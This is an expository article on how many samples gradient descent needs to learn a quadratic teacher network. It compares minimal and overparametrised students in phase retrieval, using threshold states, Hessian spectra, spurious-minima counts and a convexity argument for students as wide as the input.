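# Does overparametrisation let randomly initialised gradient descent generalise from fewer samples than a minimal network needs?

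## The teacher–student setting and what counts as enough samples

Overparametrisation means giving a neural network more adjustable weights than its task requires. A neural network passes an input through layers of simple units to produce an output, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between units until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. Very large networks work well in practice, which is surprising because they have enough weights to memorise their examples and do no better than guessing on new inputs. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard image-classification networks easily fit randomly assigned labels. When trained on the true labels, the same kind of network generalises, meaning it also classifies most images outside the training set correctly.

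Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematical account of when learning from examples works, is not much help here. Its guarantees depend on the capacity of a class of functions, roughly how flexibly the class can fit any set of labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the guarantees weaken as capacity grows, that a neural network's capacity is related to its number of weights, and that the resulting bounds are vacuous for modern networks. Read naively, the theory implies that a larger network should need more examples than a smaller one that can do the same job.

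Width might help by adding capacity, since a wider network (one with more units in its hidden layer) can represent functions that a narrow one cannot. It might also make the search easier, if training a narrow network tends to get stuck where training a wide one does not. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) supports this second explanation in a simplified model whose widths grow in proportion to the input dimension. In that model, training reaches the global minimum if the network is wide enough and otherwise gets trapped at a higher loss. Width may also have almost no effect. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, found that extra hidden units speed up learning only modestly when training uses each example once. *Deep lifts* (2026)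 removes the search by studying a learner that picks its weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the training labels, so any generalisation that remains cannot come from the training method.

To tell these possibilities apart, it helps to have a task that a small network can already solve exactly. If a larger network then needs fewer examples, the cause must lie in the search rather than in extra capacity. *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová, 2020) makes such a comparison and reports that a very wide network needed about 2 examples per input dimension, while the smallest adequate network needed about 7.

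### Teacher, student and loss

Their task comes from the teacher–student setting, which *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) traces back to work by Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida on the perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights. The experimenter fixes a network, the teacher, and keeps its weights hidden. The inputs are n random vectors, each a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the teacher labels each one. A second network, the student, then trains on the n input–label pairs. Unlike with real data, the experimenter knows the right answer and can compare the student with the teacher directly. Because the labels contain no noise, any remaining error comes from too few samples or from a failed search.

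The teacher has m* hidden units and the student has m. The student is a minimal network if m = m* and overparametrised if m > m*. The ratio α = n/d is a convenient measure of sample size, because what usually matters is how the number of samples n scales with the input dimension d.

The sharpest results concern quadratic networks. A hidden unit in such a network takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and the network outputs the average of the squares:

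$$f_*(x)=\frac{1}{m^*}\sum_{i=1}^{m^*}(w_i^*\cdot x)^2,\qquad f(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(w_j\cdot x)^2 .$$

The left-hand function is the teacher and the right-hand one the student. Each w is a vector of d weights, and only the student's change during training. The student's error on its n training samples is the empirical loss,

$$L_n=\frac{1}{4n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_k)-f_*(x_k)\bigr)^2 ,$$

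and the same quantity averaged over the whole input distribution is the population loss. Training can only see the empirical loss. Generalising means making the population loss small.

Gradient descent lowers the empirical loss by moving all the weights a small step in the direction of steepest decrease, over and over. In the limit of very small steps it becomes gradient flow, which for the quadratic network moves each weight vector according to

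$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(f_*(x_k)-f(x_k)\bigr)\,(w_j\cdot x_k)\,x_k .$$

Each sample pushes w_j along the sample's input x_k, with a strength equal to the student's current error times the unit's weighted sum. If all the weights start at zero, all the weighted sums are zero and the weights never change, which is one reason to start from random weights. A random weight vector also has a slight chance alignment with the teacher's, of order 1/√d, which training has to amplify. The formula above is for full-batch training, which uses all n samples at every step. One-pass training uses each sample for one step and then discards it, and this difference matters for explaining the gap between 2 and 7.

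Quadratic networks owe their tractability to a change of variables. The student's output equals

$$f(x)=x^\top A\,x,\qquad A=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}w_jw_j^\top ,$$

where A is a symmetric d × d matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Everything the student computes depends on its weights only through A. Many different sets of weights share the same A: as Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, point out, one can rotate the hidden units into one another without changing the output at all. The teacher has a matrix of its own, A*, and Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová express the population loss in terms of the two matrices alone. In the normalisation used above it is

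$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl((A-A^*)^2\bigr)+\tfrac14\bigl(\mathrm{tr}(A-A^*)\bigr)^2 ,$$

which is zero exactly when A = A*. A student can therefore match the teacher perfectly on every possible input while none of its individual weights resembles the teacher's.

When m = m* = 1, the label is y = (w*·x)², and the student has to find a single hidden vector from the squares of its projections. This older problem is called phase retrieval, a name from optics and X-ray crystallography, where detectors record the intensity of a wave and lose its phase. With real numbers the lost phase is only a sign, so w* and −w* produce identical labels and no method can tell them apart. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) treats phase retrieval as the simplest case of neural-network training that is still non-convex, meaning that its loss can have valleys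 that do not lead to the solution. Here it is the baseline for a minimal student. The overparametrised version keeps the one-unit teacher and gives the student more units.

### How overparametrised is overparametrised?

Papers use the word for at least three conditions, and a result proved under one need not hold under another.

The weakest condition for overparametrisation is m > m*, meaning that the student has more hidden units than the teacher. With a one-unit teacher, a two-unit student meets it. A much stronger condition is m ≥ d, meaning that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. Many of the clean theorems about quadratic networks need this condition, because only then can the student's matrix A be any symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. A narrower student can only produce matrices of rank m or less. The remaining condition is md > n, meaning that the network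 has more weights than training samples. This is the condition closest to the worry about memorisation.

With d = 100 and a one-unit teacher, the teacher and the minimal student each have 100 weights. A student with m = 2 has 200 weights, so it is overparametrised relative to the teacher, but it has fewer weights than samples when n = 300. When n is below 100, even the minimal student has more weights than samples, though it is no larger than the teacher.

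A student with m = 100 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights, but its function depends only on the matrix A, which has 100 diagonal entries and 4,950 distinct off-diagonal entries. That makes 5,050 numbers, or d(d+1)/2 in general. The other 4,950 directions in weight space are rotations that leave the output unchanged. Doubling the width again, to m = 200, doubles the weights to 20,000, but the function still depends on 5,050 numbers. The capacity of a quadratic network therefore stops growing once the hidden layer is as wide as the input, and any benefit of going wider would have to come from the search. ReLU networks, the kind in common use, have no such limit, which is one reason to be careful about applying results for quadratic networks to them.

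Even 5,050 free parameters is a lot for a problem with 100 unknowns. At 200 samples, the wide student has about 25 free parameters per label, and the minimal student has 0.5. If parameter count alone determined generalisation, the wide student would fail.

### Four thresholds

There are also two standards of success. The weaker is weak recovery, which means estimating the teacher's weights better than chance. For a one-unit teacher, the measure is the overlap between an estimate ŵ and the true weights w*, |ŵ·w*| / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w*‖), which is 1 for a perfect estimate up to sign. A random guess has an overlap of about 1/√d, or roughly 0.1 at d = 100 and 0.01 at d = 10,000. Mondelli and Montanari (2017), in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, require the overlap to stay above some fixed positive number as n and d grow together. Rotations complicate this measure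 when there are several hidden units, so Annesi and colleagues measure the size of the whole table of overlaps between student and teacher units.

Perfect recovery means matching the teacher's function exactly, with zero population loss. Proofs often establish a very slightly weaker result. For example, *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines strong recovery as an error that shrinks to zero as n goes to infinity. A method can achieve weak recovery without ever getting near perfect recovery, so a sample count means little unless we know which of the two it is for.

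It also means little without knowing who or what is doing the recovering. For perfect recovery, four different quantities go by the name of sample threshold:

- The information limit is the smallest number of samples from which some method, however slow, can find the teacher. It has nothing to do with the student. The method may also know things that a student is never told, such as that the teacher has a single hidden unit.
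- The efficient limit is the smallest number from which a known method succeeds in a time that grows only polynomially with d. It can fall when somebody invents a better algorithm.
- The uniqueness threshold is the number above which only the teacher's function, out of all the functions the student can represent, fits the training data exactly.
- The gradient-descent threshold is the number above which gradient descent from random weights actually arrives at the teacher's function.

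The argument over width is mostly about how the uniqueness and gradient-descent thresholds move. Widening the student cannot lower the uniqueness threshold and may raise it, because a wider student can represent everything a narrower one can and perhaps other functions that also fit the samples. This is the classical reason to expect wider networks to need more samples. The gradient-descent threshold can move either way. Above the uniqueness threshold, zero empirical loss guarantees the right answer, so gradient descent can fail only by getting stuck in a spurious minimum (a local minimum of the loss that does not give the teacher's function) before it reaches zero loss. Below the uniqueness threshold, it can reach zero loss and still be wrong, unless it happens to favour the teacher among the many solutions that fit, which would be an implicit bias of the training method.

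A narrow student might have enough data to determine the teacher and still get stuck during training, while a wide one easily reaches zero training loss but needs more data before zero loss implies that it generalises. Overparametrisation saves samples if the narrow student needs more extra data to avoid getting stuck than the wide student needs to rule out the additional functions it can represent.

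In phase retrieval, the minimal student's uniqueness threshold is d + 1 samples, or about 1 per dimension when d is large. Given d samples, each label fixes the size of one projection of w* but not its sign. Each choice of signs gives d linear equations in d unknowns, and solving them gives a weight vector that fits all the data. The 2^d choices give 2^d vectors, in pairs that differ only by an overall sign and so compute the same function. At d = 100 that is about 6 × 10²⁹ distinct functions with zero empirical loss, one of which is the teacher. One more sample rules out all the others with probability 1. If a minimal student needs several times as many samples, the excess is due to the search, since d + 1 samples already determine the teacher's function.

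### Reference values for phase retrieval

Physicists and statisticians have worked out precisely how many samples phase retrieval with Gaussian inputs needs, and three thresholds serve as benchmarks for gradient descent. Weak recovery needs 0.5 samples per dimension, perfect recovery by any method needs 1, and perfect recovery by message passing, an iterative inference algorithm that does not follow gradients, needs about 1.13.

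The value 0.5 may look too small, since it leaves half as many equations as unknowns. But weak recovery only asks for a hint of the right direction. If the labels were the projections themselves, with their signs, any positive ratio would do. Squaring removes the easiest clue, because x and −x now get the same label and an average of inputs weighted by their labels cancels out. What survives is the way the spread of the inputs varies with the label: inputs with large labels tend to lie along w*, in one direction or the other, and inputs with labels near zero are nearly perpendicular to it. A spectral method exploits this by forming the matrix

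$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}T(y_k)\,x_kx_k^\top ,\qquad T(y)=\frac{y-1}{\sqrt{2\alpha}+y-1},$$

with the labels scaled to average 1, and taking the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as its guess. The function T gives negative weight to inputs with below-average labels, which pushes the guess away from directions known to be wrong. Mondelli and Montanari proved that below 0.5 samples per dimension no method of any kind beats chance, and that above it a spectral method does.

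The value 1 for perfect recovery agrees with the count of sign choices. Recovery without the signs needs just one extra sample if computing time is unlimited. Mondelli and Montanari also mention a figure of 2 samples per dimension for real-valued phase retrieval, at which a single set of inputs can identify every possible teacher. This is a separate result from the wide student's 2, as it involves no wide student and no training.

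Message passing needs α above 1 because of how its estimate improves. Each round refines a guess using the labels, with a correction term that prevents it from counting the same evidence twice. Let ρ be the strength of the true signal in the guess, relative to a fixed level of noise. Chen, Shen and Xu (2026), in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*, show that while ρ is small, each round multiplies it by about √(2α), plus a random fluctuation. This factor exceeds 1 exactly when α exceeds 0.5, and the accidental alignment of a random start then grows until it is substantial, after which growth slows. For α between 0.5 and 1.13, ρ settles at a finite value, which even just below 1.13 corresponds to an overlap of only about 0.92. Above 1.13, ρ does not settle and the overlap gets arbitrarily close to 1, so the final accuracy jumps at this threshold.

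Barbier and colleagues computed this threshold as 1.128 and were inclined to think that no efficient algorithm could do better. For noiseless labels, that was wrong. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) gives a polynomial-time method that recovers the teacher from d + 1 samples, using a lattice technique to work out the missing signs, and credits a very similar algorithm from 2017. So for exact labels the efficient limit matches the information limit. However, the guarantee covers only exponentially small noise, and the running time, though polynomial, soon becomes impractical as d grows. Message passing is still the usual yardstick for practical methods.

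The three numbers also depend on the inputs being independent Gaussians. *Phase retrieval in high dimensions* (Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) tabulates them for other kinds of random input. When the input matrix has orthogonal columns, the limit for perfect recovery by any method stays at 1 sample per dimension, while message passing needs 1.5 to beat chance and about 1.58 to recover the teacher fully.

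Earlier sharp analyses mostly started message passing from a spectral guess, which left open whether a random start would require more samples. Chen and colleagues show that message passing from random initial values reaches both thresholds, 0.5 and 1.13 samples per dimension, in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with n. So if gradient descent on a minimal student needs far more than 1.13 samples per dimension, the random start alone cannot be the reason.

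## How many samples gradient descent needs with a student of the teacher's size

Searching for a one-unit teacher by gradient descent takes a minimal student several times the 1.13 samples per dimension that message passing needs.

With unlimited data, gradient descent would find the teacher easily. If the student's weight vector w and the teacher's w* both lie on a sphere of radius 1, with overlap q = w·w*, the population loss reduces to 1 − q². This loss is highest on the equator, the set of weight vectors perpendicular to w*, and falls all the way from there to w* and −w*. A random start lies almost exactly on the equator, but even the slight slope there leads to the teacher. Spurious minima therefore come from finite sampling. The n samples add random bumps to 1 − q², and these determine where training goes near the equator because the true slope there is tiny.

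### Threshold states

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues simulated this spherical version of phase retrieval at d = 16,384. They kept the student's weights at the teacher's length, so training only had to find a direction. At α = 6 (about 98,000 samples), neither the training loss nor the test loss reached zero. At α = 12, some runs found the teacher, while others stayed on a plateau for a very long time. At α = 18 and α = 24, the training loss quickly fell to zero.

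To understand the plateau, they repeated the runs with random labels, which carry no information about any teacher. The training loss slowly settled at a value above zero. With real labels, the loss first approached the same value, then either stayed there or dropped to zero. So early in training, the student lowers its loss about as far as it could on random labels, without aligning with the teacher.

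Physicists had already seen this behaviour in spin glasses, magnets whose atoms interact in random ways. In spin glasses, gradient descent from a random start ends in threshold states, which are the most numerous spurious minima and have a fairly high loss. They are marginal, meaning that their smallest curvature is zero, so they are barely minima. Deeper minima and the solution also exist, but a random start in high dimension almost never falls in their basins of attraction. Whether gradient descent succeeds therefore depends only on the threshold states, and it can succeed while a huge number of other bad minima remain.

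### How a downhill direction appears

The Hessian describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them: positive where the loss bends up, negative where it bends down. For the one-unit student on the sphere,

$$H(w)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}c_k\,x_kx_k^\top-\mu I,\qquad c_k=3(w\cdot x_k)^2-(w^*\cdot x_k)^2 ,$$

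where μ corrects for the curvature of the sphere itself. Each sample adds curvature c_k along its own input. With unlimited data, a point on the equator has curvature −2 in the teacher's direction and 0 in every other direction along the sphere.

With finite data, the zero eigenvalues spread into a continuous band, the bulk, which widens as α falls. The teacher's direction is visible only if its negative curvature is strong enough to stand out from the bulk.

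A simpler matrix shows how sharp the change is. It is a large symmetric matrix of random noise, whose eigenvalues fill the interval from −2σ to 2σ, with curvature −s added along one hidden direction. If s is below σ, the smallest eigenvalue stays at −2σ and its eigenvector has no overlap with the hidden direction. Once s exceeds σ, the smallest eigenvalue drops to −(s + σ²/s) and the squared overlap becomes 1 − σ²/s², which is 0.75 at s = 2σ. This is the BBP transition, named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché, who described it in 2005 for a related kind of random matrix. In phase retrieval, raising α shrinks the noise relative to the signal, so the transition happens at a particular number of samples per dimension.

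At a threshold state, the bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues has its lower edge at zero, so an eigenvalue that drops below the bulk is negative. Below the transition, threshold states are minima that trap the student. Above it, they are saddles with one downhill direction, which points partly towards the teacher.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues observed this in a run with d = 2,048 and α = 10. The training loss approached the plateau, the smallest eigenvalue separated from the others at about step 1,210, and the loss then fell to zero. They also measured the Hessian when training reached the plateau, for dimensions from 512 to 8,192. Up to a certain α, the lowest eigenvector had almost no overlap with the teacher. Above that α, the overlap rose quickly. The variation between runs peaked at the crossover, as it does at a phase transition.

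Predicting the critical α also requires the joint distribution of the student's output and the teacher's label at the threshold states, because the numbers c_k depend on both for each sample. The paper estimates this distribution with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics that averages over random datasets by treating several copies of the system at once. The critical α is then the value at which the outlying eigenvalue just touches the bulk, the edge of the bulk is at zero, and μ agrees with the loss gradient. This gives α ≈ 13.8. The estimate uses a simplified form of the replica method, which predicted the height of the plateau in 1,000 simulated runs well but not perfectly.

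### Why simulations succeed at about 7

The same paper also reports how often gradient descent reached zero test error, for dimensions from 32 to 8,192. A large fraction of runs succeeded well below α = 13.8, and in general below about 7. The 2020 comparison of a minimal and a very wide student also gives 7 for the minimal student, against 2 for the wide one. The figure of 7 is empirical and comes from networks of moderate size, and the paper could not explain why it was so far below its prediction. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own runs at d = 16,384, where α = 12 still gave mixed results. One doubling of the dimension seems too little to account for the difference.

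Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, found a mechanism that lets finite networks succeed with fewer samples. They used a slightly different loss, which divides each squared error by 1 + y, where y is the label. This stops samples with very large labels, which occur occasionally in phase retrieval, from dominating the Hessian. With this loss, the Hessian at a random start already has a downhill direction towards the teacher once α exceeds 1.13. This value equals the message-passing threshold, but the match looks accidental because the value changes with the constant in the denominator. At the threshold states, the downhill direction appears only at α = 6.55, or 6.9 using the replica method's distribution of outputs and labels.

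Between 1.13 and 6.55, training starts with a useful direction but loses it as the loss falls. The formula for c_k above is for the plain squared loss, but it gives some intuition for why. When the student fits a sample exactly, c_k becomes twice the label, which is positive and largest for inputs that lie along w*. Each sample that the student fits by chance, while its weights are still perpendicular to the teacher's, therefore bends the loss upwards in the teacher's direction, so memorising the labels removes the useful direction.

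The student escapes only if its overlap with the teacher becomes substantial before the downhill direction disappears. The overlap starts at about 1/√d and grows exponentially while the direction lasts, so it needs a time proportional to log d. The direction disappears after a time that does not depend on d. At α ≈ 5.05, for example, Bonnaire and colleagues compute that it lasts until t = 3. In an infinitely large network, the direction therefore always disappears first. But the overlap has to grow only about 45-fold at d = 2,048 and about 1,000-fold at d = 1,000,000, which takes less than twice as long. Any network that one can simulate is thus small enough to benefit from the downhill direction, and the apparent threshold rises slowly, with log d.

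To test this explanation, they removed the head start by projecting out the teacher's component of the weights for 60,000 steps. This held the student on the equator while its loss fell. Then they released it. Ordinary random starts at d = 512, 1,024 and 2,048 had succeeded at α well below 6.55. After the constrained phase, their success curves moved to larger α and nearly coincided at around 5.5. This supports the explanation but leaves a gap between 5.5 and 6.55, which the paper tentatively attributes to further finite-size effects. In the opposite experiment, they started the student along the lowest eigenvector of the initial Hessian, and it recovered the teacher from about 2.14 samples per dimension. A better starting direction therefore removes most of the need for extra samples, even with the same loss and student.

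For the plain squared loss, 7 seems too low for a very large minimal student and 13.8 a better estimate of its limit. This rests on an approximate calculation, and nobody has simulated dimensions large enough to see the success rate settle.

### Counting the spurious minima

The account so far assumes that descent ends in the most numerous minima. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, checked this assumption by counting minima. The Kac–Rice formula gives the expected number of points on the sphere where the gradient of a random function is zero. It integrates the probability density of a zero gradient over the sphere, weighted by the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant. Adding conditions on the Hessian restricts the count to points that are likely to be minima. The expected number grows or shrinks exponentially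 with d, and if it shrinks, there are almost surely no such minima.

They applied this to the loss of Bonnaire and colleagues with 0.01 in place of 1 in the denominator. On the equator, spurious minima occupy a band of loss values that narrows as α grows. The highest of them acquire a downhill direction towards the teacher at α ≈ 2.76, and the lowest at about 4.39. The count of spurious minima reaches zero only at about 7.49. Between 4.39 and 7.49, every point still counted has a downhill direction, because the formula includes the bulk of the eigenvalues but leaves out one outlier. Guarantees that require the count to be zero can therefore overstate the number of samples gradient descent needs.

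In simulations at d = 512 with the same constrained phase, gradient descent began to succeed near α = 4, close to where the most common minima become unstable. Failed runs ended at the loss predicted for these minima, and their Hessian eigenvalues closely followed the predicted distribution. The outputs of the trapped students track the training labels closely, although their weights have no overlap with the teacher's. This is a small-scale example of fitting the data without generalising, in a network with far fewer weights than samples.

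The count is an average over datasets, so a few unusual datasets with very many minima can inflate it. According to the paper, a more careful average should lower its instability thresholds.

### Is the threshold a constant times d?

The calculations above give a fixed number of samples per dimension, but they come from physics arguments, and the simulated thresholds drift upwards with d. If the drift never stopped, the number of samples needed would grow as d log d. Simulations alone can hardly settle whether it stops, because log d only doubles between d = 100 and d = 10,000. The older proofs that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite don't settle it either, because they guarantee success only when n exceeds d by a factor of some power of log d.

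Kovačević and colleagues proved that with one common loss the logarithm is real. The correlation loss rewards the student for giving large outputs where the labels are large:

$$L_{\text{corr}}(w)=-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}y_k\,(w\cdot x_k)^2=-\tfrac12\,w^\top A_n w,\qquad A_n=\frac2n\sum_{k=1}^{n}y_k\,x_kx_k^\top .$$

Full-batch gradient flow on the sphere turns w towards the top eigenvector of A_n, like the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix. With unlimited data, the top eigenvector is w*, with eigenvalue 6, and all the other eigenvalues are 2. With n samples, a single extreme label can pull the top eigenvector away from w*. A sample with label y_k adds roughly 2y_k/α to the curvature along its own input, which is nearly perpendicular to w*. The largest of 7,000 labels is typically around 14, and the largest of 7 million around 28. The largest label grows like 2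 log n, so at any fixed α the curvature along a few extreme samples' inputs eventually exceeds the curvature along w*.

The proof makes this comparison exact by splitting the sum of the matrices y_k x_k x_kᵀ into the teacher's direction and everything perpendicular to it. The teacher's entry is of order n, while the largest eigenvalue of the perpendicular part is at least about d log n. If n is much smaller than d log d, that eigenvalue is larger than the teacher's entry, and the final overlap with the teacher tends to zero. One-pass training needs the same order of samples in this setting, so reusing the data does not help here.

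This failure differs from getting stuck in a threshold state because the flow does reach the global minimum of the correlation loss, but that minimum points the wrong way. With quadratic activation, this loss has no spurious minima on the sphere. The squared loss does not have the same flaw, since above d + 1 samples only the teacher's function brings it to zero. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a minimal student trained on the squared loss needs the logarithm, but it does suggest that the initial weights matter. A student with very small weights has outputs near zero, so its squared-loss gradient is almost the same as the correlation-loss gradient, and at first it would also turn towards the extreme samples.

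Capping the activation removes the problem. Kovačević and colleagues let the teacher and the student square their weighted sums only up to a fixed size, beyond which the output is constant. Gradient flow on the correlation loss then reaches an overlap close to 1 when n is at least a large enough constant times d. The matrix that drives the flow now depends on w, so they bound it for all w at once. They write it as A_n, built from the capped labels, minus a correction that involves only samples on which the student's output hits the cap. These samples are rare for every w, so the correction is always small. At every point on the sphere, the top eigenvalue therefore stays near 6, the next stays near 2, and the top eigenvector lies close to the teacher. The flow can stop only at an eigenvector of the current matrix, and all but the top one are unstable, so a random start avoids them with probability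 1.

This argument gives weak recovery but no running time. For perfect recovery, the same paper uses the squared loss, again with the capped activation, and starts the student from a random direction with length d⁻¹⁵. While the weights are tiny, gradient descent acts like the power method on A_n and finds the teacher's direction before the student's own cap has any effect. The weights then grow to roughly the right length. Near the teacher, the gradient always has a component pointing away from w*, so each step against it shrinks the error by a constant factor. The number of steps is proportional to log d, and the number of samples needed is again a constant times d. The theorem, from June 2026, does not give the constant's value, so it does not show whether the threshold is nearer 2 or 20.

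Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, do compute values. They study full-batch gradient descent with the Huber loss, which squares small errors and grows only linearly for large ones. They prove that, as d grows, the student still has no overlap with a phase-retrieval teacher after any fixed number of steps. They also prove exactly when the Hessian at that point has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the teacher. They hypothesise that this eigenvalue governs training over the following log d steps, and their simulations support this.

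Standard random-matrix results do not apply directly because the weights depend on the same samples as the Hessian. Exact descriptions of a fixed number of steps cannot cover the roughly log n steps that a random start needs, so Chen and Shen (2025), in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, start from a spectral guess to avoid the slow early phase.

The predicted threshold is 3.6 for a one-unit student with the activation 9(1 − e^(−z²/9)), which is close to z² for small z and levels off at 9. It is about 6.0 for a student with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU. The teacher's activation is z² in both cases. In runs with d from 1,000 to 4,000 and 60 trials per setting, gradient descent switched from failure to success close to these values. Success meant an overlap of at least 0.5, so these are thresholds for weak recovery.

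Both thresholds also rise during training. The GeLU threshold is about 4.35 at random initialisation and 5.85 after ten steps, while the threshold for the levelled-off quadratic rises from 2.0 to 3.2 over the same period. Bonnaire and colleagues' finding that early descent makes the landscape worse therefore also holds for different losses.

Montanari and Wang also suggest why gradient descent needs more samples than necessary. In their analysis, the early steps of training assign a weight to each sample through the loss and the activation, and the later steps run a spectral method on the matrix with those weights. The best possible weights would allow weak recovery from 0.5 samples per dimension, but the weights that training produces are much worse. With GeLU, they are less efficient by a factor of 12. Montanari and Wang add that the replica-based calculations are qualitatively right but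 not in general exact, even in the limit of large d, which is another reason to treat 13.8 as an estimate.

Slow training also complicates every measured threshold. In their runs with a GeLU student at d = 5,000, the student took about 100 steps to find the teacher at α = 15 and about 300 at α = 10, and the delay grows as α approaches the threshold from above. If a simulation stops too soon, these slow runs look like failures and the measured threshold is too high, whereas a small d makes it too low.

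The table collects the results for one-unit students trained from a random start.

| Loss and activation | Samples per dimension as d grows | Simulations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, quadratic | 13.8 (approximate) | most runs succeed before about 7, d up to 8,192 | Sarao Mannelli and colleagues |
| Squared loss divided by 1 + y, quadratic | 6.55 or 6.9 (approximate) | about 5.5 after a constrained phase | Bonnaire and colleagues |
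| Squared loss divided by 0.01 + y, quadratic | between 2.76 and 4.39 (approximate) | about 4 after a constrained phase | Maillard and colleagues |
| Huber loss, GeLU | 6.0 (partly proved) | about 6 | Montanari and Wang |
| Huber loss, levelled-off quadratic | 3.6 (partly proved) | about 3.6 | Montanari and Wang |
| Correlation loss, quadratic | at least of order log d (proved) | rises with log d | Kovačević and colleagues |
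| Correlation or squared loss, capped quadratic | a constant of unknown size (proved) | almost independent of d (correlation loss) | Kovačević and colleagues |

For a suitable loss and activation, a minimal student learns from a constant number of samples per dimension. This is still a well-supported conjecture for the plain squared loss with an uncapped quadratic activation, the setting that the figure of 7 comes from. Even with a single hidden unit, the constant varies almost fourfold between losses and activations. Width is therefore only one of several ways to change how many samples gradient descent needs, and the figure of 7 applies to one particular loss at moderate dimensions.

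## How many samples it needs with a student as wide as the input dimension

A student with at least as many hidden units as input dimensions escapes the minima that trap a minimal student. If a teacher network produced the labels, it reaches zero training loss from almost every random start. It can still learn the wrong function, so the number of samples it needs depends on how much data rules out every other function that fits. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová put this at 2 samples per input dimension for a one-unit teacher. Their claim about training is solid, but the figure of 2 is less certain because its proof has a gap and some evidence points to a limit nearer 3.

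### The loss as a function of one matrix

Since the student computes xᵀAx and the teacher xᵀA*x, the empirical loss is, up to a factor of 2,

$$E_n(A)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(x_k^\top(A-A^*)\,x_k\bigr)^2=2L_n .$$

Each term is the square of an expression linear in A, so E_n is convex. This means that on the line segment between any two matrices, the loss never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one.

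The same loss is not convex in the weights, and a small example shows what extra units change. Let d = 2 and let the teacher be w* = (1, 0). The samples (1, 1) and (1, −1) both get the label 1. A one-unit student fits them with the teacher's weights (1, 0), but also with (0, 1). Any continuous path between these two solutions passes through a point where the two weights have equal absolute value. At that point the student outputs 0 instead of 1 on one of the samples, so the loss is at least 1/8.

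In terms of A, the two solutions are the diagonal matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1). Every matrix diag(1 − t, t) between them also fits both samples, so there is no longer a hill between the two solutions. These intermediate matrices have rank two, so a student needs at least two hidden units to produce them. The extra unit also lets the student fit the samples with infinitely many wrong functions, which have population loss t². A third sample, (2, 1) with label 4, rules them out, since their output there is 4 − 3t, which equals 4 only when t = 0.

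Gradient flow on the weights turns into an equation for A alone:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-(AG+GA),\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_k)-f_*(x_k)\bigr)\,x_kx_k^\top .$$

G is the gradient of E_n at A. Unlike in ordinary gradient descent on a convex function, A multiplies the gradient, so A cannot grow in a direction where it is exactly zero. Its rank never changes in finite time, because all hidden units follow dw_j/dt = −G w_j with the same G, so the weights at time t are some invertible matrix times the initial weights. A student with m < d units therefore stays among matrices of rank m, which do not form a convex set. A student with m ≥ d random units starts with a full-rank A and can approach any matrix without negative eigenvalues, including the teacher's rank-one matrix, as t goes to infinity.

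### Why a wide student always fits its training data

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues proved that if m ≥ d and each unit's initial weights come from any distribution with a probability density, such as a Gaussian, gradient flow converges with probability 1 to a matrix with zero empirical loss, for any number of samples. They first use a standard result about gradient flows to show that the starting points that lead to a saddle have zero total volume, so a random start ends at a local minimum. They then show that when m ≥ d, a local minimum in the weights is also a local minimum in A. The loss is convex in A, so this minimum is global, and its loss is zero because A* achieves zero loss.

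Width matters here because it guarantees an idle unit. Suppose training has stopped at a positive loss, so that G w_j = 0 for every unit. If the units' weight vectors spanned all d directions, G would be zero and A would already minimise the convex loss. So they don't span, and with m ≥ d units this means that one of them is redundant. Rotating the units into one another, which leaves the output unchanged, can bring that unit's weights to zero. Giving the idle unit small weights εu then changes the loss by about

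$$\Delta E_n\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{m}\,u^\top G\,u .$$

If G has a negative eigenvalue, setting u to the corresponding eigenvector lowers the loss, so the student was at a saddle. If G has no negative eigenvalue, convexity implies that no matrix without negative eigenvalues has a lower loss than A, which is impossible because A* has zero loss. A minimal student has no idle unit for finding such a direction, because its only unit is already in use.

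A width of d is enough for this, but may be far more than necessary. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for coded diffraction patterns, a structured kind of measurement, with a width that grows only like a power of log d.

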